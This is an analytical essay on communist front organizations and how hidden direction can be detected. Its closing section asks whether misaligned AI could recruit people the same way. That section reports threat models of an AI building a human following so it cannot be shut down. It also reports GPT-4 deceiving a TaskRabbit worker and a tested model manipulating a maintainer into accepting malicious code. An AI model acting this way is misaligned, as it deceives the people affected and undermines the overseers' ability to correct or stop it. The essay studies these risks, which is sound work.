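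A member who wanted to know who directed an organization would have learned more by asking who had chosen its secretary than by reading its accounts. Communists or Soviet officials held the secretary's post, alone or with others, in every organization that had its own office, while sources of income varied much more. Moscow supplied most of the money for Münzenberg's enterprises, though often reluctantly and after urgent appeals, according to *John Green, Willi Münzenberg*, a review of Green's 2019 biography. The American League raised most of its own money, but its Washington branch still defended the Nazi-Soviet pact. The founder's name was also an unreliable guide, since Viola Ilma, who founded the American Youth Congress, was not a communist and lost control of it at its first meeting.

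A careful outsider could usually find out that communists were running an organization, but it was much harder to learn what Moscow had told them to do with it. Friedrich Adler took about eight months to establish the League Against Imperialism's link with the Comintern, and even he did not have the secret instruction for communists to stay in the background. Robert Young, who wrote the foreword to Petersson's study, says the organizers deliberately made such activities opaque to outsiders and that historians could recover the story only after the Moscow archives opened.

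Some people supported the network without joining anything. Gruber lists proletarian theatre groups among WIR's offshoots, and someone who bought a ticket to one of their plays had little reason to ask who was in charge.

Exposure alone did not end any of the seven organizations. Adler's report drove away many of the League's socialists, but the League lasted another ten years. None of the memberships discovered a hidden core, voted it out and carried on with the organization's original cause.

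### Deceived or willing

*Double Lives* (1994), the American novelist Stephen Koch's book about Münzenberg and the writers around him, made the boldest case that the fronts relied on deception. In *Puppets on a string*, Koch (1995) wrote that Lenin and Stalin saw early on that the revolution had to use non-communist opinion in every field. Münzenberg built covertly controlled networks to do this and enlisted writers, clergymen and film-makers "wittingly or unwittingly".

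This argument holds even if some members were not fooled. A front worked best when its members were sincere, so their sincerity is not evidence that they acted independently. Münzenberg's letters support Koch on this point, especially the one in which he wanted the non-communists at Brussels to keep believing that they led the congress. The novelist Manès Sperber, who worked for Münzenberg, remembered scientists, composers and lawyers who would sign almost anything he gave them. The New York Review of Books adds that dozens of the people who signed Münzenberg's petitions had no idea who he was.

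McIlroy and Campbell make a separate argument for central direction from Moscow, based on how party leaders behaved. The British leaders accepted the turn of 1935 without complaint, and the party changed course again in 1939, 1941 and 1947. If the leaders were following their own judgement, only "an extraordinary series of coincidences" could explain why they always came into line with Moscow in the end. Harry Pollitt, the party's general secretary, opposed the change of 1939 and lost his post until 1941. His case strengthens the argument for central direction, because the party overruled its own leader.

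Koch damaged his case by claiming much more than he could prove. According to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that Hitler and Stalin had secretly collaborated over the Reichstag fire trial, and he repeated this without documentary proof in a revised edition. He did withdraw a claim that Münzenberg had masterminded the publicity for Sacco and Vanzetti. Times Higher Education's *Stalin's little helper* was more favorable, calling the book "substantial and well-documented" on the Soviet manipulation of Western intellectuals. In an exchange of letters with Koch, Michael Scammell, his critic in The New York Review of Books, thought that readers had objected partly because they could not tell what kind of book it was.

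Koch also divided the intellectuals into categories that were too neat. In Kirkus Reviews' summary, some broke away quickly, others were "more easily hoodwinked", and the rest were diehard believers. The summary places Romain Rolland among the hoodwinked, but he kept a sealed diary of his doubts while defending the Soviet Union in public.

Social historians start with the people who joined. Braskén (2014) set out to write the first comprehensive history of Workers' International Relief (WIR) and its message of international solidarity. Reviewing Braskén's later book, Tilmann Siebeneichner praised it for showing how workers' networks spread ideas of a different world community between countries.

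The best argument on this side is that Moscow could order a campaign but could not make anyone care about it. The Comintern controlled the communist women's movement completely and still could not attract women from outside the party. The people whom fronts did attract had their own reasons for taking part, and some, like Nehru, benefited considerably. Koch's theory explains the names on the committee's letterhead well, but it is much less useful for explaining why tens of thousands of Berliners went to a WIR festival.

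Some of these attachments also outlasted the orders. McIlroy and Campbell quote the British historian Eric Hobsbawm, who wrote in 2002 that the Popular Front still shaped his political thinking. In 1953, long after the party had moved on, MI5 heard that his colleagues considered him out of date for the same reason. Hobsbawm and other communist historians had planned the journal *Past and Present* as a "popular front" of historians. Two non-communists would join the board only if the journal stopped calling itself "a journal of scientific history", and the communists agreed. Because the non-communists could set a condition and have it met, they were partners, even though communists had planned the journal.

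The same group of historians also provides some support for the other side. Hobsbawm and his friend E. P. Thompson accepted the party's new policy in the early Cold War, although both preferred the old one. Thompson left the party in 1956. The next year he wrote that he had been duped by the trial of László Rajk, the Hungarian interior minister, and had been "a casuist here and perhaps an accomplice there". By his own account he had been deceived, had made excuses and had perhaps helped, all within a few years, so a scheme that gives each person a single label will misdescribe people like him.

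### Evidence that could settle it

Internal letters are the best evidence that a front was being directed. If a front carries out an instruction found in a letter, coincidence is unlikely. Letters are poorer evidence of what members believed, because the organizers wrote most of them and had reason to boast of their control. The archives have not produced agreement about Münzenberg himself either. McMeekin found an obedient functionary, while scholars at a 1992 conference in Aix-en-Provence, some of whom had also used East German and Soviet files, saw a flawed hero of the left.

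The surviving membership figures are largely totals. Historians would need individual records to check whether those who stayed in the American League after August 1939 were mostly communists or mostly people who had joined because they hated war. The records would have to show when each person joined, whether they belonged to the party and when they last paid dues.

Historians can test both views by looking at how an organization responded when the party line changed. If Communist direction mattered most, the office should have changed its position first, quickly and without consulting anyone. If the members' own aims mattered most, branches should have argued, reached different conclusions and lost the people whose cause the new policy had abandoned. Both patterns can occur in the same organization, so historians need to study the office and the branches separately. Private diaries are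 the best evidence of what people knew, but few sympathizers left one as revealing as Rolland's.

### Arendt on the screen that faced two ways

Koch and his critics argue mainly about what fronts concealed from outsiders. Hannah Arendt (1958), a German-born political philosopher, thought fronts also misled the party's own members. In *Origins of Totalitarianism* she called fronts the most strikingly new organizational device of the Nazi and Bolshevik movements before they took power.

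Outsiders usually first met the movement through its sympathizers, who made it seem respectable because they looked like ordinary citizens and held its beliefs in a milder form. To party members, the same sympathizers represented the outside world. A member who met them saw normal people who apparently shared his convictions, only less firmly. He could conclude that the world was full of secret allies who lacked the courage to go as far as he had. The front therefore spared him the shock of discovering how strange his beliefs seemed to most people.

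Arendt saw the same arrangement repeated further inside the movement. Ordinary party members had jobs and families, and they represented the normal world to the full-time militants, just as sympathizers did to ordinary members. The leaders could always add a more radical group at the centre, which pushed the older groups outwards. Her best examples are Nazi, such as the SS, which began as an elite within the SA. She also thought this protection made members underestimate the risks they were running.

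The part of Arendt's theory that says fronts reassure party members fits some of the communist evidence. Communists who believed the membership figures that Münzenberg and Browder gave would have thought they had far more friends than they did. But the theory works best if party members spend time with sympathizers, and most American communists never joined the League. Some young communists in the Youth Congress also felt uneasy rather than reassured.

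Arendt was also probably wrong about who first divided a movement's followers into members and sympathizers. She believed that the early relief societies and the Friends of the Soviet Union began as nothing more than their names suggested, and that Hitler was the first to propose the division, citing the second volume of *Mein Kampf*, which she dates to 1927. But Münzenberg had told the Comintern in 1922 that relief work was primarily political, and its executive committee had adopted its resolution on sympathizing mass organizations in March 1926.

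Her remarks on the party line are more useful for recognizing a front. Stalin changed the line so often, she argued, that no amount of Marxist education could help a communist work out what to do next. He could follow the line only by repeating each morning "what Stalin had announced the night before". Constant reversals trained party members to be loyal to the leadership rather than to any policy. Sympathizers had no such training, and most had been drawn in by the policy. An observer therefore had the best chance of telling members from sympathizers when the line sharply reversed.

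### Lasswell's tests

The American political scientist Harold Lasswell looked for signs of hidden direction in what organizations printed. *Lasswell's Propaganda Concept Goes to Court* (Rantanen, 2026) describes how the Justice Department commissioned him to analyse suspected foreign propaganda for trials between 1939 and 1941. His group developed eight tests, which he hoped courts would adopt. He discussed them in a chapter of *Language of Politics* (1949), which he edited with Leites. The examples in the last column are invented.

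| Test | What the analyst looks for | What it might look like in a front's magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Avowal | Open identification with one side | An editorial declares support for the Soviet Union |
| Parallel | The same themes as a known propaganda channel | It takes up each subject that the party newspaper does |
| Consistency | Agreement with a party's declared aims or instructions | Nearly every article serves an aim in a Comintern resolution |
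| Presentation | An uneven balance of praise and blame | Soviet factories are always good and British ones always bad |
| Inner | Heavy reliance on one side for material | Most of its facts come from Soviet publications |
| Concealed source | Borrowed material without attribution | It reprints a *Pravda* article under an American name |
| Distinctiveness | Vocabulary typical of one side | It calls social democrats "social-fascists" |
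| Distortion | Omissions and changes that favour one side | A report on Finland leaves out the Soviet invasion |

A front would try to pass the avowal test, so the parallel and consistency tests matter most. Both need a known source for comparison, such as a party newspaper or a published set of instructions.

In 1939 Lasswell and three colleagues examined Soviet magazines and books that a company called Bookniga distributed in the United States. They classified items as favourable, unfavourable or neutral, and found that the magazines presented the Soviet Union as a success and the United States almost always unfavourably. This was unsurprising, since *Moscow News* was well known to be Soviet. The count also had little bearing on the charge against the company's officers, which was that they had left facts about their contracts with a Soviet supplier out of their registration. That could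 be proved from documents.

Friedrich Auhagen's 1941 trial was closer to the problem of a front. Auhagen, who had taught at Columbia University, set up an American organization whose magazine, *Today's Challenge*, promoted the idea that German and American interests need not conflict. Lasswell's team drew up four Nazi propaganda aims, partly from *Mein Kampf*, and counted the articles that went against them. These made up 12.5% of *Today's Challenge* and 22.9% of its successor, *The Forum Observer*, compared with 94.2% of *Reader's Digest* and 98.6% of *The Saturday Evening Post*. The jury convicted Auhagen of failing to register as a German agent.

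If all the other articles count as consistent with Nazi aims, they made up 87.5% of Auhagen's magazine, *Today's Challenge*, but only 5.8% of *Reader's Digest*. A randomly chosen article from *Today's Challenge* was therefore about 15 times as likely to be consistent with those aims as one from *Reader's Digest*, and more than 60 times as likely as one from the *Post*. The team had chosen the *Post* because it was strongly isolationist and, they assumed, as close to Nazi ideology as a mainstream magazine came. The *Post*'s low share suggests that wanting to stay out of the war did not by itself make a magazine read like German propaganda.

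The differences are impressive, but the team looked at only a few issues of each magazine, and neither of the mainstream ones admired Hitler. To show that someone directed *Today's Challenge*, the study also needed an American magazine whose editors sincerely admired Germany and took orders from nobody, which might have scored much the same. Lasswell himself insisted on separating what a text contained from any conclusion about its author's intentions. Rantanen adds that he overlooked possible bias in the American magazines he used as a standard. She also questions whether scholars should have helped to enforce laws that limited free speech.

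### Two reversals and the odds

Comparing publications over time gives better evidence than comparing them at a single date. Lasswell liked fixed categories partly because they let him plot how a publication's content changed. An analyst could use such plots to check whether a suspected front's content changed at the same time as Moscow's.

Suppose that 10 of 100 organizations are under communist direction and 90 are independent. Directed organizations reverse their position with Moscow nine times in ten, and independent ones do so once in ten. When Moscow reverses, 9 directed organizations and 9 independent ones follow. The odds that an organization is directed therefore rise ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1, if it follows one reversal.

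If Moscow reverses again, and the second response does not depend on the first, about 8.1 directed organizations and 0.9 independent ones will have followed both times. The odds that an organization that followed both times is directed are then 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Following both reversals multiplies the original odds by 9 × 9 = 81. If an organization follows once and refuses once, the odds return to their original value, because the refusal divides them by 9.

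The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Many people with no link to Moscow changed their minds about the war when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. If 4 in 10 independent organizations did so, that reversal would multiply the odds by only 2.25, and the two reversals together would multiply them by about 20. The second reversal also adds little if independent groups that followed the first were nearly certain to follow the second, for example because their members all read the same pro-Soviet newspaper.

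Sincere admirers of Soviet policy cause a more serious problem. Suppose that 10 of the 90 independent organizations consist of people who trust the Soviet government's judgement and, 8 times out of 10, reverse their position when it does, without instructions from anyone.

| Type of organization | At the start | Follow one reversal | Follow both | Share of those that follow both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
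| Directed | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 53% |
| Independent admirers | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 42% |
| Other independent organizations | 80 | 8 | 0.8 | 5% |

The two reversals almost rule out ordinary independent organizations, but they barely help distinguish directed organizations from those made up of admirers, multiplying the odds between these two types by only about 1.27. Resignations make the distinction harder because members who disagree leave after each reversal, so an independent society can become a society of admirers without anyone taking it over.

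The speed of a policy reversal helps to distinguish organizations directed by the party from groups of admirers. Admirers have to hear about the new policy, make sense of it and persuade their colleagues, whereas a secretary with instructions can act at once. If, for example, half of all directed organizations reverse within a day, but only one in twenty groups of admirers does, a reversal that fast makes the odds that an organization is directed ten times higher. In 1941 the American Peace Mobilization changed its name and began to change its policy within a day. A small committee of admirers could have done the same, however, so the best evidence is still a letter of instruction or a witness like Mrs Barr, who said that a party official had rewritten her radio talk.

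Reversals also couldn't help someone decide whether to join a new organization, because it had not yet changed its line. They could still ask who had appointed the secretary, whether an ordinary member could put a motion on the agenda, and whether the organization had ever criticized the Soviet Union. A group of sincere admirers of the Soviet Union might never have criticized it, but would have no reason to avoid the first two questions.

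## Whether AI systems could recruit people in the same way

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry about misaligned systems, which have aims their makers did not intend. One fear is that such a system would gain influence through people instead of by force. It might do useful work for a popular cause, and the cause's supporters might never learn what was directing them. They would be unwitting members, like the Japanese women in the famine campaign.

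Nobody seems to have documented an AI system recruiting people the way Communist fronts did. The evidence consists of arguments about future systems, experiments on persuasion and a few incidents that resemble parts of that process.

### Two versions of the worry

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay on an internet forum about AI, describes a hypothetical AI system that understands people very well but runs only in a few large data centres. Because people could still shut it down, seizing physical control would be too risky. Instead, it tries to make as many people as possible unwilling to shut it down.

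The system first wins over people prone to fanatical beliefs, whom the author puts at 25 to 30% of the public. Institutions then adapt to this following, and the upper classes join out of conviction or self-interest. The system gives the most devoted a religious message, talks to the middle group about prosperity, and tells the powerful that resistance is hopeless and that they may as well help. Those who see through the simpler messages have a reason to keep quiet. The arrangement resembles the layers that Arendt saw in totalitarian movements.

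The essay gives no evidence for the figure of 25 to 30% and calls the whole scenario very uncertain. For it to happen, AI would have to spend a long time able to sway large numbers of people but unable to take physical control, and one system would have to be well ahead of the rest. Rapid progress in AI makes such a long stage less likely. One reader replied that an international limit on the computing power used to train AI could prolong this stage, and that a persuasive system would then try to talk people out of the limit.

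Most supporters in this scenario know that they are supporting an AI system but do not know what it intends to use their support for. They are closer to the Social Democratic ministers in Saxony in 1923 than to the unwitting members of a front. The ministers knew that they were governing with Communists but did not know what the Communists were planning.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes an AI system that works through ambitious people, backing several at once and then concentrating on those who make progress. The essay argues that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte show how much power one politically gifted person can acquire, and that a patient system could wait for a crisis as Lenin did. As evidence that people are already easy to influence, it cites users who developed delusions in long conversations with chatbots and began acting in the chatbots' interest, sometimes ruining their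 own lives. It concedes that these people were probably more mentally ill than average.

The argument from famous dictators relies mainly on those who succeeded, though the essay acknowledges that most people with such ambitions fail. The argument also overstates the role of persuasion. Rákosi was a skilled politician, but he needed the police and the Soviet army to take power.

### Whether people would push back

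*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* began as an argument with a friend, who objected that a hacker can take over a computer in a moment, but people in a society notice strange events, adapt and resist. The history of the fronts partly supports this objection, because societies learned to recognize fronts, but slowly. Adler and the Labour Party publicly identified communist fronts, but some Labour politicians went on speaking for one of them, and Americans joined new fronts for years afterwards. Many who joined had not heard the warnings or did not mind.

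A different objection compares AI systems to expert advisers. Advisers often have biases and may exaggerate the dangers in their own field. Politicians sometimes trust them too much, but advisers rarely end up controlling the people they advise, and democracies have survived their influence. AI systems may be similar, as long as decision-makers can still understand the questions they are deciding.

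But an AI assistant could do much more than an adviser. It might summarize an official's documents and choose which messages the official sees, including those from people who disagree with it. If its advice had usually been good, the official would have little reason to check a particular claim, and an official who ignored its advice might fall behind rivals who trusted their own assistants. An official who relied on one assistant for everything would be much like the busy, inattentive president in Gitlow's recipe for a front. The comparison with advisers is therefore most reassuring for officials who keep human staff and other sources of information.

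### A Russian front with AI in the office

The closest recent parallel to a communist front was run by people rather than by an AI system. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that Russian operators had run the Social Research Center, an organization in Latin America. It claimed to study the Indian diaspora there and India's relations with the region, but the operation behind it mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation.

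The centre employed local people, who apparently did the research in good faith and produced much of what it published. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that the employees "had no idea" they were working for Russians. The operators seem to have controlled the centre through an invented person called Mia Clark.

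Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. ChatGPT had no aim of its own. OpenAI thought the operation closely resembled those from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

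### Which parts of a front an AI system could supply

Communists in a fraction needed party discipline to vote as one. Copies of an AI model have had the same training, so they may behave alike without such discipline. But they do not all have the same task. One copy may be working for a landlord and another for the tenants, and they would act together only if the model had some aim that overrode both sets of instructions. Most organizations let only people vote, so copies of a model could swing a vote, as a disciplined bloc did, only in an online group that did not check who its members were.

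The secretary's work suits AI much better. AI systems can already draft resolutions and answer letters at very little cost. A model that did this for thousands of clubs would have a wider reach than any Comintern official had. But a club can change its software more easily than it can remove a popular secretary, provided somebody on the committee still knows how to do the work.

Sponsors would be harder to find. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations describes a way around the problem in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The International Burke Institute, which appears to be at the centre of another Russian operation that used ChatGPT, listed as affiliates at least three current or former Council experts who had never heard of it. Münzenberg's relief committee had used Einstein's name in the same way. The institute's posts reached few people, and a name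 used without consent is much less useful than a willing sponsor. Lord Marley toured the United States for the committee and Lansbury vouched for the League in print, and neither would have done so without meeting the people who asked. An AI system would probably need human helpers to win over sponsors like these.

Unlike the Comintern, an AI system has no treasury. To fund a front, it would have to spend its users' money, steal, or persuade people to donate, and large payments usually require someone's legal name. This is an obstacle at the start, but perhaps not for long, because a front can raise most of its own money, as the American League did.

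A cause would be the easiest part to supply, because the supporters already exist. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably Chinese, that posted complaints about data centres raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in discrediting such complaints, and foreign support does not make them wrong, just as it did not make the communists' campaigns against colonialism wrong. A reader of *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* expected people who campaign for AI systems to have legal personhood to be early targets. Those campaigners would at least know that AI systems stood to benefit.

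### What persuasion experiments have found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations among 6,923 people. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. They measured each effect against a control group that chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

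| Human persuaders | Their preparation | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, 4 of them world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid preparation in all | 9.7 | 4.1 |
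| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the systems to human length and speed, the systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, but inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

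The fourth study compared an AI system with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Relative to the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who had talked to the AI system gave 21.3 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by an overlapping team, also found sizeable effects on behaviour.

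This fourth study resembles the famine appeal of 1921 more than the others do, because hardly anyone objects to helping children. It also tests only the first step of recruitment, since a front needs people who come back. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another pound and could no longer detect any effect on their donations. The effects on opinions also mostly faded. Among people who answered again after a median of ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

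Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert persuasion over a longer period in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot for eight weeks that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

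Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer scale the gap was smaller but still about tenfold, at 0.034 standard deviations against 0.36. The result suggests that a chatbot cannot easily change someone's politics while helping with other things, though even one point could matter, since it would be a million people among 100 million users.

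People went to meetings of the League Against Imperialism to hear about colonialism, so the organizers did not have to wait for the subject to come up. They concealed only who had arranged the meetings and why, and they did not need to change many minds because most of the audience already opposed colonial rule. These experiments measure how well AI can change opinions, but Münzenberg's main skill was organizing people who agreed with him. An AI system that is a mediocre persuader could therefore still run an effective office.

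### Whether it helps to know

If people were much warier of AI than of other people, an AI system would have a strong reason to hide, and exposure would do it a lot of damage. The evidence is mixed. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and Britain to judge different kinds of campaign outreach, and report that people rated outreach lower when it used AI and when it tried to persuade. But people can disapprove of a message and still be persuaded by it. In *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, Hedrih (2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages moved opinion by almost 10 points, whether they were labelled as written by an AI system or by a human expert.

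Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, found that people were less guarded when they knew they were talking to an AI system. Participants discussed everyday questions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. All of them were talking to an AI system, but the researchers told some that their partner was human. Those who knew it was AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind, and were persuaded more. People may defend their political loyalties harder than their views on everyday questions.

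Telling people what the system is trying to do works better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people in Britain talked to a chatbot working on behalf of a policy campaign. Only the disclosure varied, and the chatbot persuaded people less when they were told that it intended to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), even a short general warning before the conversation gave some protection.

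Similarly, many members of the American League stayed although they could easily learn of the Communist Party's role in it, but they might have left if they had known what the party wanted the League for.

### Weak effects outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the laboratory results have not carried over to politics. In the 2026 American midterm elections, one campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7%, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or 17 to 34 of every 10,000 people contacted. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans did worse than the polls had predicted.

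The reply rate is the best evidence for this argument, because the experiments paid people for their attention and a campaign usually cannot. The election result is much weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and an advertisement is not a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking with an AI system moved opinion 41 to 52% more than reading a message it had written.

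Tadepalli also says that foreign influence operations using AI are ineffective, citing OpenAI's first report on them, in which none scored above 2 on a six-level scale of reach. But a month before Tadepalli's article appeared, OpenAI had given a 5 to the operation behind the Social Research Center, the first time it had disrupted one at that level. Unlike most networks of fake accounts, that operation had employees, an office of sorts and a stated purpose.

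In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) shares Tadepalli's doubts about real-world influence and distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them so that they cannot. Front organizers did both, giving people good reasons to support a cause while hiding who was in charge.

### Incidents from 2025 and 2026

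Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, notes that the comments came from dozens of accounts and the researchers reviewed them before posting. Some accounts were presented as belonging to a black man or a survivor of sexual assault, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported that the researchers told the forum's moderators only after collecting the data.

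The accounts posted 1,783 comments, and The Decoder reports an 18% success rate for the version that tailored its arguments to the user. The researchers' draft found AI comments three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by the awards users give to comments that change their minds (Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*). People on this forum have asked to hear opposing arguments, so they are probably easier to persuade than most. The researchers decided not to publish the results, and Reddit's chief lawyer threatened legal action (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

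The users did not know they were talking to AI, but the researchers, not the AI, chose the aim. The experiment shows that dozens of AI accounts could take part in a well-moderated forum for four months without the moderators finding out. It is much weaker evidence about recruitment, since the accounts did not ask anyone to join or do anything.

The campaign to keep GPT-4o was almost the reverse. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users who had become attached to GPT-4o protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. It withdrew the model again in February 2026, despite further protests. The campaigners knew that GPT-4o was an AI system, and nothing suggests that it organized them or tried to preserve itself. The campaign more likely arose because OpenAI had trained the model to please its users and it did so very successfully.

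The episode is still relevant to the worry because it shows that people will campaign for an AI model without any deception. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagined a likeable system of this kind attracting a group of talented people who then sought power for it. The reader's personal impression, which was not based on a survey, was that the people who declared their love for such models were mostly older and about four fifths women, while the engineers and security experts such a system would need seemed fairly resistant.

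AI systems have also obtained help from people who were not attached to them. In a test before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker was deceived, but testers had given the model its goal. Since early 2026, AI agents have been able to book people for errands through a website called RentAHuman. Workers can expect from the site's name that their client will be an AI, but they do not necessarily know whose instructions it is following.

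The incident closest to this kind of recruitment happened during a test in the summer of 2026. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a model went beyond its instructions to solve a cybersecurity problem. Among other things, it tried to manipulate the maintainer of an open-source software project into accepting malicious code. Nobody had approved the deception, so the model chose it itself. However, it was still working on its assigned task, and the institute does not describe any larger aim. It also needed one person's cooperation only once, whereas a front needs many people for years.

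### States, conversations and records

The Comintern and the Russian operators in Latin America each had the backing of a state, so neither depended on persuasion alone. A misaligned AI system would start without that backing, and its provider could retrain it or switch it off. It would also need people for most physical work, at least until robots could replace them. But a government or an AI company might use a persuasive system on the public for its own reasons, and readers of *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* thought this at least as likely as a system acting by itself. The people the system recruited would then be working for humans, as the members of the communist fronts were.

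Chatbots usually talk to one person at a time, which would both help and hinder a hidden organizer. Münzenberg's speeches and newspapers had to suit everyone who might hear or read them, but a chatbot can tell each user something different, and users do not normally see each other's conversations. Users could still compare what they were told, which would be embarrassing if the messages contradicted each other. Private conversations are also a poor substitute for meetings like the one that moved Gumede to tears. To build that kind of loyalty, a system would have to bring its supporters together, and they could then begin to ask questions.

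The greatest practical difference may be how soon the records can be examined. The Comintern's instructions for the League Against Imperialism stayed secret for decades, but when people use a chatbot through a company's website, the company can keep the conversations and examine them within days. OpenAI saw the Russian operators' internal reports because the operators used ChatGPT. Brandt argues that AI companies should publish such findings regularly because they see activity that governments and social media companies may miss.

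Providers can also limit what their models will do. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could strengthen or weaken people's belief in a conspiracy, but instructing them to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting one. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

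These safeguards depend on the provider. Anyone can run a downloaded model on their own computers, where the company that made it can't see how it is used. A company that benefited from its model's influence would also have little reason to look for it. Even complete records might not reveal a misaligned model's direction. If copies of a model acted together only because they had the same training, investigators would find no written instructions and would have to test the model itself.
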